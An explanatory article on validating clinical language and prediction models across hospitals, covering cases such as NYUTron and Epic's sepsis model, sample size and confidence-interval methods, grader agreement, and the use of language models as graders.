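A model's performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained NYUTron, a BERT-type model, on 7.25 million notes from four NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York. They then fine-tuned it to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would return within 30 days.

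| Test | Period | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out notes | January 2011 to May 2021 | 0.841 |
| Later notes | June to December 2021 | 0.802 |
| Live test on 29,286 discharges | January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

The first test is internal. The other two are external only in that their notes come from a later period, since the hospitals and record system were the same. The researchers used the later notes because a random split does not reflect practice, where a model is used on patients who come after its training data was collected. Patients with notes in both the training and test sets may also have raised the first score, since the 506,740 notes came from 413,845 people and the paper does not describe a split by patient.

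In the live test, NYUTron flagged 82% of the patients who returned, and 21% of the patients it flagged did return. About 11% of all discharged patients returned, so the estimated risk for a flagged patient was roughly twice the average. A hospital that had seen only the first AUROC would have expected somewhat better performance.

The same study compared two of the hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. Fine-tuning the model on the test hospital's own notes gave a higher AUROC than fine-tuning it on the other hospital's, whichever notes it had been pretrained on. Both versions were tested on the same patients, so the gap could not come from one hospital's patients being harder to predict.

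In the invented example, Hospital A's model scored 90% at Hospital A and 85% at Hospital B. Suppose Hospital B trains a model on its own letters and that model scores 86% on Hospital B's test. Most of the five-point fall would then be due to Hospital B's letters being harder, and about one point to Hospital A's model having been trained elsewhere.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Lang1, NYUTron's successor, on predicting readmission in the Boston records of MIMIC-III. The version tuned in New York scored only 1.2 points of AUROC below the version tuned on MIMIC-III. Llama-3.2 1B, a general model, scored 2.5 points higher when tuned in New York than when tuned on MIMIC-III, perhaps because the New York data had more labeled notes.

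This is good evidence that what the models learned in New York was useful in Boston. It is weaker evidence that moving a model barely reduces its performance, because the Boston version was trained on fewer examples. With as many labeled notes as New York had, the Boston version might have done better by a wider margin.

### Whether rankings carry over

A hospital choosing between models may not need their scores to stay the same between internal and external tests, as long as the best model stays the best. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AIPatient Arena* with 12 general and medical models, without tuning any of them for the task. Each model acted as a doctor, spending up to 15 turns questioning a simulated patient built from a real record, and then gave a diagnosis and treatment plan. GPT-5 graded each consultation on eight dimensions, deducting points for listed faults.

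The main cohort had 437 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. The external cohorts had 119 patients from case reports and 67 from the inpatient records of a psychological counseling service. The external tests included 11 models because one was no longer available.

GPT-5.5 came first in all three cohorts, with weighted averages of 3.76, 3.71 and 3.75 out of 5. Based on the published averages, the rank correlation was 0.94 between the main cohort and the case reports, and 0.85 between the main cohort and the counseling records, where 1 would mean an identical order. The middle ranks changed more. On the case reports, HuatuoGPT-o1 rose from fifth to third, and on the counseling records, GPT-5 dropped from second to fourth. Many of these models are only a few hundredths of a point apart, so small changes in rank may be due to chance.

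GPT-5.5's average stayed steady, but some of its individual scores changed a lot. Its score for information coverage, which measures how completely the model takes a history, fell from 2.48 in the main cohort to 1.44 on the counseling records, the lowest of the 11 models. Its scores for handling vague answers and for medication safety rose by 0.51 and 0.32, which nearly canceled out the fall. GPT-4o had the best information coverage on those records, 2.91, but the lowest overall average. A psychiatric service that wanted help taking histories could choose poorly if it followed the overall ranking.

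Niu and colleagues conclude that their framework captures real differences between models instead of quirks of one dataset. The models' stable order across cohorts supports this, but GPT-5 graded every cohort, so any preference it has for certain styles of answer, including its own, would help keep the order stable. The exercise also tests the framework more than the models. MIMIC-III was not internal data for the models, because nobody tuned them on it, and published case reports may well have been in their pretraining text.

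### The record of older medical AI

Drops in performance at external validation were common before language models. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms for reading medical images, all with reported internal and external performance.

| Change from internal to external performance (0 to 1 scale) | Algorithms |
|---|---|
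| Any fall | 70 of 86 (81%) |
| Fall of 0.05 or more | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 of 86 (24%) |

Performance usually fell on external tests, but about half the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the change, so readers cannot use the review to predict how far a particular algorithm's performance will fall. The studies also used different measures, so these proportions give only a rough idea of what to expect from language models.

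A score may also hold up in external testing because the test cases are easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes a comment from the review about an external set of breast ultrasound images that contained "very straightforward examples". Testing at a hospital much like the first one may have the same effect.

Selective publication could make the overall results look better than they are. If half of the teams whose algorithm fell by 0.10 or more never published the result, there would be another 21 such algorithms, and the true proportion would be 42 of 107, or 39%, instead of 24%. Nobody knows how many studies are missing. For well-known commercial products, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because an outside team has a more newsworthy paper if the product fails.

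The best-known failure is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a regression formula that used structured hospital data. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The paper calls this substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

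Part of that difference may come from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. If so, the external score is more relevant to a hospital, but the gap between the two scores does not come only from moving the model between hospitals.

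Epic replied in part that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUROCs for a sepsis model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so one external result was not enough to describe the model's performance. Studies can differ in method as well as in patients, because researchers have to decide whether to score such a model once per patient or at every prediction it makes during a stay.

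Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, appears to perform much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model had a low positive predictive value and produced many alerts.

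*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that version 2 is a different kind of model, trained locally and on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The improvement should therefore not be credited entirely to a better formula. Testing a locally trained model on the same hospital's later patients is closer to NYUTron's live test than to the Michigan test of version 1, which used a formula developed elsewhere.

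## How the size of the test set limits the claim

The external tests described so far ranged in size from 39 ultrasound reports to 288,130 intensive care notes. The number of cases determines a score's precision, or how much it could have shifted by chance with a different selection of cases, while their source determines which patients or documents the score describes. Suppose a model is intended for Hospital B but is tested on 100,000 discharge letters that Hospital A labeled from its own records. If the model got 90% of them right, the margin of error would be only about 0.2 points, but the score would describe only Hospital A. Testing it on 30 letters from Hospital B would measure its performance there, but the same score would have a margin of about 11 points.

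### The margin of error

When each output is either right or wrong, the standard error measures how far the observed accuracy typically falls from the true one:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent cases. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. At 90% accuracy the results are:

| Cases | Correct | Margin | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
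|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | ±11 points | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 40 | 36 | ±9 points | 81% to 99% | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | ±6 points | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | ±2 points | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 30 cases the simple interval also runs past 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by including only those true accuracies that could plausibly have produced the observed score. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

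(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on 80,000 simulated test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test cases, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and a basic Bayesian method did well even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a size above which the simple interval is safe, but they warn in the title against using it with fewer than "a few hundred" cases. The Wilson interval takes no more work, so it makes sense to use it for any small test or any score near 0% or 100%.

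The simple formula fails when a model gets a perfect score. If a model makes no errors in 30 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. But a model that is wrong 10% of the time would still get through 30 cases without an error about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is 0.04. The perfect score therefore makes an error rate well above 10% unlikely, but it gives almost no indication of whether the rate is 1% or 8%. After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such cases. Many studies are far smaller. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found that at least a quarter of the studies they covered had sample sizes below 30.

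F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple average over cases. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow.

### Detecting a drop between two tests

A comparison of internal and external scores has two margins of error, one for each test. Researchers plan for this by choosing the power they want, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each test set is about:

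n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If Hospital A's model has a true accuracy of 90% at one hospital and 85% at the other, detecting the fall takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 letters in each set. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 200 in each, and a fall to 88% about 3,800. If the internal set is so large that its error is negligible, about 400 external letters are enough to detect the five-point fall.

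With 40 letters in each set, a study would detect that fall only about one time in ten. The rest of the time it could report "no significant difference", which a reader might take to mean that the model transfers well. The Turkish ultrasound study had 40 reports in its internal test and 39 in its external one, so it could have missed a substantial fall or shown one by chance.

A small test set can still show a large fall in accuracy. The injury-code model's accuracy was 0.713 on 244 external patients, with a Wilson interval of about 0.65 to 0.77. Its internal accuracy of 0.897 is far above that range, so the small sample does not justify the paper's description of the fall as slight.

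Comparing two models on the same letters takes fewer letters than testing them on different ones, because some letters are hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each question. In an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. Even so, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference would take about 969 independent questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The inputs to this calculation were invented, though Miller considers them reasonable. Paired analysis cannot be used to compare one model's internal and external scores, because the two test sets contain different cases.

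### A large internal test or a small external one

A team with a limited budget may have to choose between labeling thousands of letters from Hospital A and a few dozen from Hospital B. Suppose the model's true accuracy at Hospital B is 85%, and a very large internal test at Hospital A gives 90%. The internal result overestimates accuracy at Hospital B by 5 points, and labeling more letters from Hospital A will not reduce that error.

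The external sample has no such bias, but it has more random error. Its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n), which equals 5 points when n is 51. With more than about 50 external letters, the small test therefore has a smaller typical error than the enormous one. The break-even point depends on how much performance really changes:

| True accuracy at Hospital B | Error of the internal estimate | External letters needed to match it |
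|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 points | 264 |
| 85% | 5 points | 51 |
| 80% | 10 points | 16 |

Nobody knows in advance how much a model's performance will change at a new hospital. In Yu and colleagues' review of imaging algorithms, about half lost 0.05 or more on external data, though the performance measure varied between algorithms. If language models behave at all similarly, one or two hundred external cases will often be more informative about performance at the new hospital than any number of internal cases.

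A test on 50 external letters is still a poor one. Its estimate is typically off by 5 points, as is the internal estimate, and its 95% margin of error is about 10 points. Its advantage is that the results show this margin, whereas an internal interval of 89.8% to 90.2% looks very reassuring but does not show that accuracy elsewhere is 85%.

### What counts as a case

The formulas assume independent cases. Notes about one patient are seldom independent, because they share a diagnosis, an author or copied text, and a model that misreads one is more likely to misread the next. Statisticians call such groups clusters. For clusters of equal size, the effective number of cases is:

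effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of notes per patient and ρ is the correlation between the results for two notes from the same patient. With 1,000 notes, ten per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the notes carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points. Collecting more notes from the same 100 patients would help very little, because the effective number of notes could never exceed 100/0.3, or 333.

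Clinical test sets often include several questions about each patient. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test with 1,664 question-answer pairs from the records of 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening or treatment, or about nine per patient. If the correlation between results on the same patient's questions were 0.3, the pairs would provide as much information as about 485 independent ones. At 0.1, they would provide as much as about 920. The true correlation depends on the task. A model that misses one question about a badly written note may also miss another about the same note, while its errors on questions about tumor size and smoking may be largely unrelated.

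Miller measured the effect of clustering on three general tests. Correcting for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. The correction uses the observed correlations within clusters, so nobody has to guess ρ. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked across the sizes they tried. A study with 15 patients cannot make up for its small sample by asking 100 questions about each patient.

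A team that asks a chatbot 30 questions ten times each has 300 answers but still only 30 questions. The paper *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. Repeats do measure the model's consistency. According to *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review of 31 studies, most studies asked each question only once, so they could not detect a model that changed its answer.

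Repeats do improve precision somewhat by averaging out the randomness in the model's output. The variance of the average score has two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Running each question more than once reduces only the part of the score's variance that comes from the model's answers changing between runs. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third and six runs by five-ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On those assumptions, 30 questions asked ten times would be as informative as 75 asked once. If the model gives the same answer every time, asking the 30 questions ten times is no more informative than asking them once.

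Asking the same question in two wordings, as the Finnish study did, tests consistency but does not add a case. Extra graders make the ratings more reliable but do not add cases either. The relevant sample size is the number of patients if the claim is about one hospital's patients, and the number of hospitals if it is about hospitals in general.

### Rare conditions and subgroups

Sensitivity is calculated only from the cases that have the condition, so even a large test set can give an imprecise estimate. Suppose Hospital B labels 1,000 letters, of which 50 record a bleed, and the model finds 45 of those 50. The margin of error for its overall accuracy is about 2 percentage points, but the Wilson interval for its 90% sensitivity runs from 79% to 96%, so the model might miss anywhere from one bleed in 25 to one in five.

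*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, a 2025 paper, gives a formula for planning such a test:

n = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (target standard error² × prevalence)

It suggests aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.0255. If sensitivity is 90%, this requires about 138 letters that record a bleed. To find that many, the hospital has to label about 690 letters if 20% of them record a bleed, or about 2,770 if 5% do.

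Checking predicted risks takes more patients when the outcome is rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 paper on complications of ovarian cancer surgery, calculates how many patients an external validation of a future model would need. For a model with an AUROC of 0.7, it would need 416 patients if 50% have the outcome, 1,538 if 20% do and 18,839 if 2% do. About 208, 308 and 377 of those patients would have the outcome, so requiring the same number of events in each case would not give the same precision.

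Subgroups divide the cases further. If 10% of the 1,000 letters concern patients over 85, the hospital has 100 letters for that group and perhaps five bleeds. Finding four of the five would be consistent with a very wide range of sensitivities. McKinney and colleagues sensibly recommend planning analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity in advance, because an overall score can hide disparities. But a study that finds no significant difference between groups this small has not shown that the model performs equally well for them. To detect a five-point difference in accuracy between two groups, the study would need about 680 letters from each, the same number needed to compare two hospitals.

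Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of finding differences that aren't real. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. *evalci* applies standard corrections across every comparison a team runs, including those it might want to leave out. The corrections make real differences harder to detect, which is a reason to choose a few important subgroups and sample more cases from them.

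### Calibration and sample-size guidance

The rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group is based partly on *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models by resampling a large dataset.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point. They simulated 100 validation studies of the ISARIC 4C covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and assumed that the model's predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the studies' estimates of the actual risk ranged from 0% to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%, so a single study of this size could make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

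Their alternative is to choose a target width for the interval around each measure, calculate the sample size each one needs, and use the largest. This requires assuming how common the outcome is, how well the model will perform and how its predicted risks are distributed. Riley and colleagues suggest starting with values from the development study, then trying others. For the covid-19 model, they assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate. The 2025 paper added measures that depend on a threshold, which for this model was a predicted risk of 30%.

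| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
| Accuracy | 0.1 | 344 |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 413 |
| Specificity | 0.1 | 675 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.1 | 579 |
| F1 | 0.1 | 552 |

The calibration slope compares the spread of the predicted risks with what actually happened, and its ideal value is 1. Here it determines the required sample size, which is 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate. At that size, the simulated estimates of actual risk varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of predicted risk. With only 100 patients who deteriorate, they varied by 20 to 25 points. Narrowing the target width for the slope to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients, and Riley and colleagues think the fairly small improvement would make that hard to justify.

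The formulas can give sample sizes that are too small when a measure is close to 1. At a risk threshold of 10%, the covid-19 model's expected sensitivity is 98.8%, and the 2025 paper calculates that 42 patients would be enough to measure it. Only about 19 of them would deteriorate, and the model would most likely flag all 19. The Wilson interval would then run from 83% to 100%, much wider than the target. In that example the other measures require far more patients, but a team interested only in sensitivity should check the Wilson interval before choosing a sample size.

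These calculations do not depend on how a model works inside, so they apply to a language model that predicts readmission as well as to a regression formula. If the model returns only a yes or a no, there are no probabilities to calibrate, and the sample size depends on the threshold measures. Guidance written for language models is less specific. McKinney and colleagues set no minimum number of cases in their 2026 primer. They ask researchers who compare systems to calculate a sample size from the smallest difference that would matter clinically, and they acknowledge that the field has not settled what is acceptable on many measures. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) builds on Riley's formulas. A Bayesian approach suits this situation because it can use a range of plausible values, while the original method needs a single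 guess.

### The cost of expert labels

Few hospitals may have the clinician time to label this many letters. At two minutes a letter, labeling 680 letters takes one clinician about 23 hours, and 2,770 letters take about 92. Harder tasks take much more work; VALID needed pairs of specialists to agree on each of its 300 diagnoses. Bowyer and colleagues cite an example from law, a set of 510 labeled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. They expect expert-labeled tests to stay small, so they concentrate on getting the intervals right.

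Stratified sampling can cut the bill. If the model flags 14% of Hospital B's letters, the team can sample the flagged and unflagged letters separately and weight the results:

accuracy = 0.14 × (share of flagged letters that are correct) + 0.86 × (share of unflagged letters that are correct)

If a model has 90% sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence is 5%, it correctly classifies about a third of the letters it flags and over 99% of the rest. The flagged letters are only 14% of the total but account for most of the uncertainty, so the best division of labels is about half to each group. For estimating accuracy, 200 letters chosen this way would be about as precise as 1,050 chosen at random. Sensitivity would not see the same gain, because missed bleeds are so rare among the unflagged letters.

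Active testing extends the idea. A second model predicts where the first is likely to be wrong or uncertain, and more of those cases go to the experts. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that this saved 15% to 28% of expert labels on four general benchmarks, compared with random selection at the same precision. The saving is useful, but at that rate a hospital that can afford 100 labels would get the precision of about 118 to 139 randomly selected ones, well short of 680.

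The cases must also be weighted to correct for how they were selected, or the score will reflect performance on the difficult letters rather than on the hospital's letters as a whole. VALID deliberately included many disputed cases, and the best model scored lower overall than on the remaining cases, which were mostly chosen at random. Every letter also needs some chance of selection, because language models tend to be overconfident and a team that labels only uncertain cases will miss some of the worst errors.

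Unlabeled records can also help. *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (2017) combines a small labeled set with many unlabeled records to estimate measures such as positive predictive value, and gets more precise estimates than the labeled cases alone give.

Pooling hospitals spreads the work, as Riley and colleagues suggest, and it also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy across hospitals from the same number of labels. Suppose true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 85%. A thousand letters from one hospital would estimate the average with a typical error of about 4.2 points, nearly all of it from the choice of hospital. A hundred letters from each of ten hospitals would reduce this to about 1.7 points. But each hospital's own score would have a margin of error of about 7 points,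 too wide to tell most of them apart.

A team that can't do any of this can make a smaller claim. Hospital B, for example, may only need to know whether accuracy is above 80%. If the model gets 63 of 70 randomly chosen letters right, the whole Wilson interval, 81% to 95%, is above that threshold. Labeling 70 letters takes less than two and a half hours.

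## Clinicians as graders, comparators and users

VALID, the Johannesburg study, had specialists write the reference diagnoses and compared the models with the hospital's ward doctors. Clinicians can also grade a model's outputs or use the model in their work. Each role supports a different claim. The table shows all four roles for Hospital A, assuming its model can also summarize letters.

| Role | What the clinicians do | Claim that a good result supports |
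|---|---|---|
| Writing the reference standard | Mark each letter for a bleed without seeing the model's answer | The model agrees with these clinicians |
| Grading | Rate the model's summaries | These clinicians find the summaries acceptable |
| Competing | Read the same letters as the model, for scoring against an agreed answer | The model is more accurate than these clinicians under the test conditions |
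| Using | Review letters with or without the model's help | Clinicians do better work with the model than without it |

None of these roles determines whether a test is internal or external. Clinicians reviewed NeuroBot, but that did not make its test external. An external test can run without clinicians if, as with a readmission model like NYUTron, hospital records show which patients were readmitted and no one has to label or grade anything.

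### Rubrics, blinding and the choice of graders

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded models' answers about health. The most common tools were five-point scales (24 studies) and the researchers' own rubrics (23). A rubric is a set of grading criteria, ideally with a definition of each score. Studies used terms differently, so "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Only 12 studies rated the potential for harm. In the others, an average accuracy score could hide a few dangerous answers.

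Most grading panels were small. Of the 71 studies, 47 had five graders or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Some studies asked clinicians to rate how understandable or empathetic an answer was, though patients are better placed to judge this.

A study in Nairobi shows how researchers can make grading more consistent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics. Physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 on history taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Three investigators agreed on an example of each score, and the graders trained by video call.

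The graders did not know which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study was about a tool. This blinding matters because graders may score a text higher or lower if they know that a model wrote or influenced it. Removing the author's name may not be enough to blind them if the model's answers are noticeably longer or tidier than a doctor's.

Korom and colleagues had 108 graders, 29 of them from Kenya. They told the graders what resources the clinics had, since a physician used to a large hospital might otherwise mark down a clinician for not ordering an unavailable scan. For questions about local care, experience in similar clinics may be as valuable in a grader as seniority.

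### Agreement between graders

Two graders can agree often simply because most outputs are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each grade the same 100 summaries.

| | Second doctor: acceptable | Second doctor: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: acceptable | 80 | 8 |
| First doctor: unacceptable | 8 | 4 |

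Suppose two doctors grade 100 summaries and agree on 84. Each doctor accepts 88, so if their judgments were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.24. If each doctor had accepted 50 summaries and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Because kappa depends on how common each grade is, a paper should report the raw agreement alongside it.

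For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more. With quadratic weights, a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

At Penda, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. On whether a visit contained an error, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the four categories, even after the training. (Korom and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a close relative that also works for more than two graders.)

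Low agreement between graders can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose each grader is right about 75% of visits and their mistakes are independent. If 40% of visits contain an error, kappa would be about 0.24. A tool that cut the true error rate from 40% to 30%, a relative reduction of 25%, would then appear to cut it from 45% to 40%, a relative reduction of only 11%. This assumes graders make mistakes equally often in both groups. If better-written notes make errors harder to spot, the tool could look better than it is.

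Averaging several graders' scores reduces this noise. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's scores have a reliability of 0.25, averaging the scores of three graders raises it to 0.50, and averaging nine raises it to 0.75. Extra graders are most useful when the score of each output matters. For comparing two large groups of visits, it is usually more efficient to grade more visits with one grader each.

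### Models as graders

Because clinicians' time is expensive, many researchers now have a language model do the grading. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 such studies. Thirteen of them (26.5%) involved no human expert, and the other 36 had a median of three experts. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested the model grader for bias.

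Agreement with clinicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but was as low as 0.47 for diagnostic reasoning. These figures come from several measures, so they give only a rough ranking of tasks. Clinicians also disagree with each other about reasoning. On HealthBench, an OpenAI test with criteria written by physicians, model graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.71 for model graders and 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians).

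Li and colleagues are more concerned about errors that the grader and the graded model share. In 27 of the 49 studies, all the model graders came from OpenAI's GPT family. If a GPT model gives outdated advice because of a gap in its training data, a GPT grader with the same gap may give that advice full marks. Comparing the grader with well-informed clinicians, rather than with a second GPT model, could expose the error.

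*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians wrote the answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five model graders scored them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. A model grader counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score had at least a 95% probability of being within 0.2 points of theirs.

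| Grader | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Best weighted combination | 5 | Mixed |

The result for the combination is probably too favorable. Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit the clinicians' scores and then compared it with those same scores, so the five matches reflect apparent performance.

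The models agreed with each other (average kappa 0.53) more than with the clinicians (0.22), so consistency between model graders is weak evidence that their grades are right. All five models gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, though the clinicians found some bias. Gemini also tended to rate longer answers higher. Its odds of giving a higher rating rose 3.4-fold for each standard deviation of extra length, compared with 1.2-fold for clinicians. Most of the models agreed less with the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English.

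The human scores also had weaknesses. Pairs of clinicians discussed any scores more than one point apart, so the study compares models with partly negotiated scores. Clinicians also tended to rate answers by other clinicians more highly, which is a bias only if those answers were no better. An earlier paper on the same project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, describes the graders as senior doctors, but four of the six had only three years' experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model could disagree with the panel because the model is right.

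The model graders in the Rwanda study had a simple prompt, and better preparation can make such graders more accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders, describes a grader whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.62 as its developers added expert examples and scoring guidelines to the prompt. *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that adjusting the scores of a panel of models to fit experts' scores improved agreement, and concludes that such a panel can be a reliable proxy for experts. This kind of adjustment can correct a grader that is always too harsh, but not one that gives almost everything the same score, as the graders in Rwanda did for demographic bias.

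The check against clinicians also needs enough cases. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians checked nine pairs of questions and answers. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) calibrated their grader on physicians' ratings of 110 cases before using it to score reports on 190 others.

The Penda study shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's grades. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, graded visits under the same instructions as the physicians. They agreed with physicians on errors in history taking slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. But they found 21.5% and 19.1% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. The models may have graded more consistently, which would obscure less of the effect. However, AI Consult also ran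 on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, so clinicians who followed its advice may have written the kind of notes that related models rate highly.

### Comparisons with clinicians

Comparisons between models and people are common; Chen and colleagues' systematic review covers 1,046 of them. The meaning of a result that favors the model depends on the conditions under which the clinicians worked.

A written case suits a language model well but removes much of what a doctor normally relies on. The doctor cannot examine the patient, ask another question, look up old records or wait a day to see whether a fever falls. Like an exam question, the case also supplies the relevant facts, though gathering them is a large part of diagnosis.

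In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a Kenyan study of written cases, graders scored answers on how well they limited the extent of possible harm. Clinicians averaged 3.16, and the models averaged 4.29 to 4.68. This is good evidence that the models wrote safer advice, but weaker evidence that they would provide safer care. Graders can only score what is written, and a clinician who would routinely warn a patient about danger signs may not write the warning down.

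Comparisons would be fairer if clinicians had their usual records, references and time. Researchers can also use decisions from real care, as VALID did with the ward doctors' diagnoses. Those doctors had met the patients, but they wrote for colleagues during a busy stay, not for a panel of graders.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for a study in Rwanda, also uses real consultations. Community health workers record their visits, and software transcribes the recordings and translates them into English. A model proposes diagnoses, a referral decision and a treatment plan from the transcript, without affecting the patient's care. General practitioners grade both the model's decisions and the health worker's.

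In this design, a silent prospective evaluation, the model has less information than the health worker, who saw the patient. But the graders also work from the transcript, so if the worker refers a child who looks very ill without saying so aloud, the referral may seem unjustified. The model also benefits from the worker's questions, so the study cannot show whether it would have asked the right ones itself.

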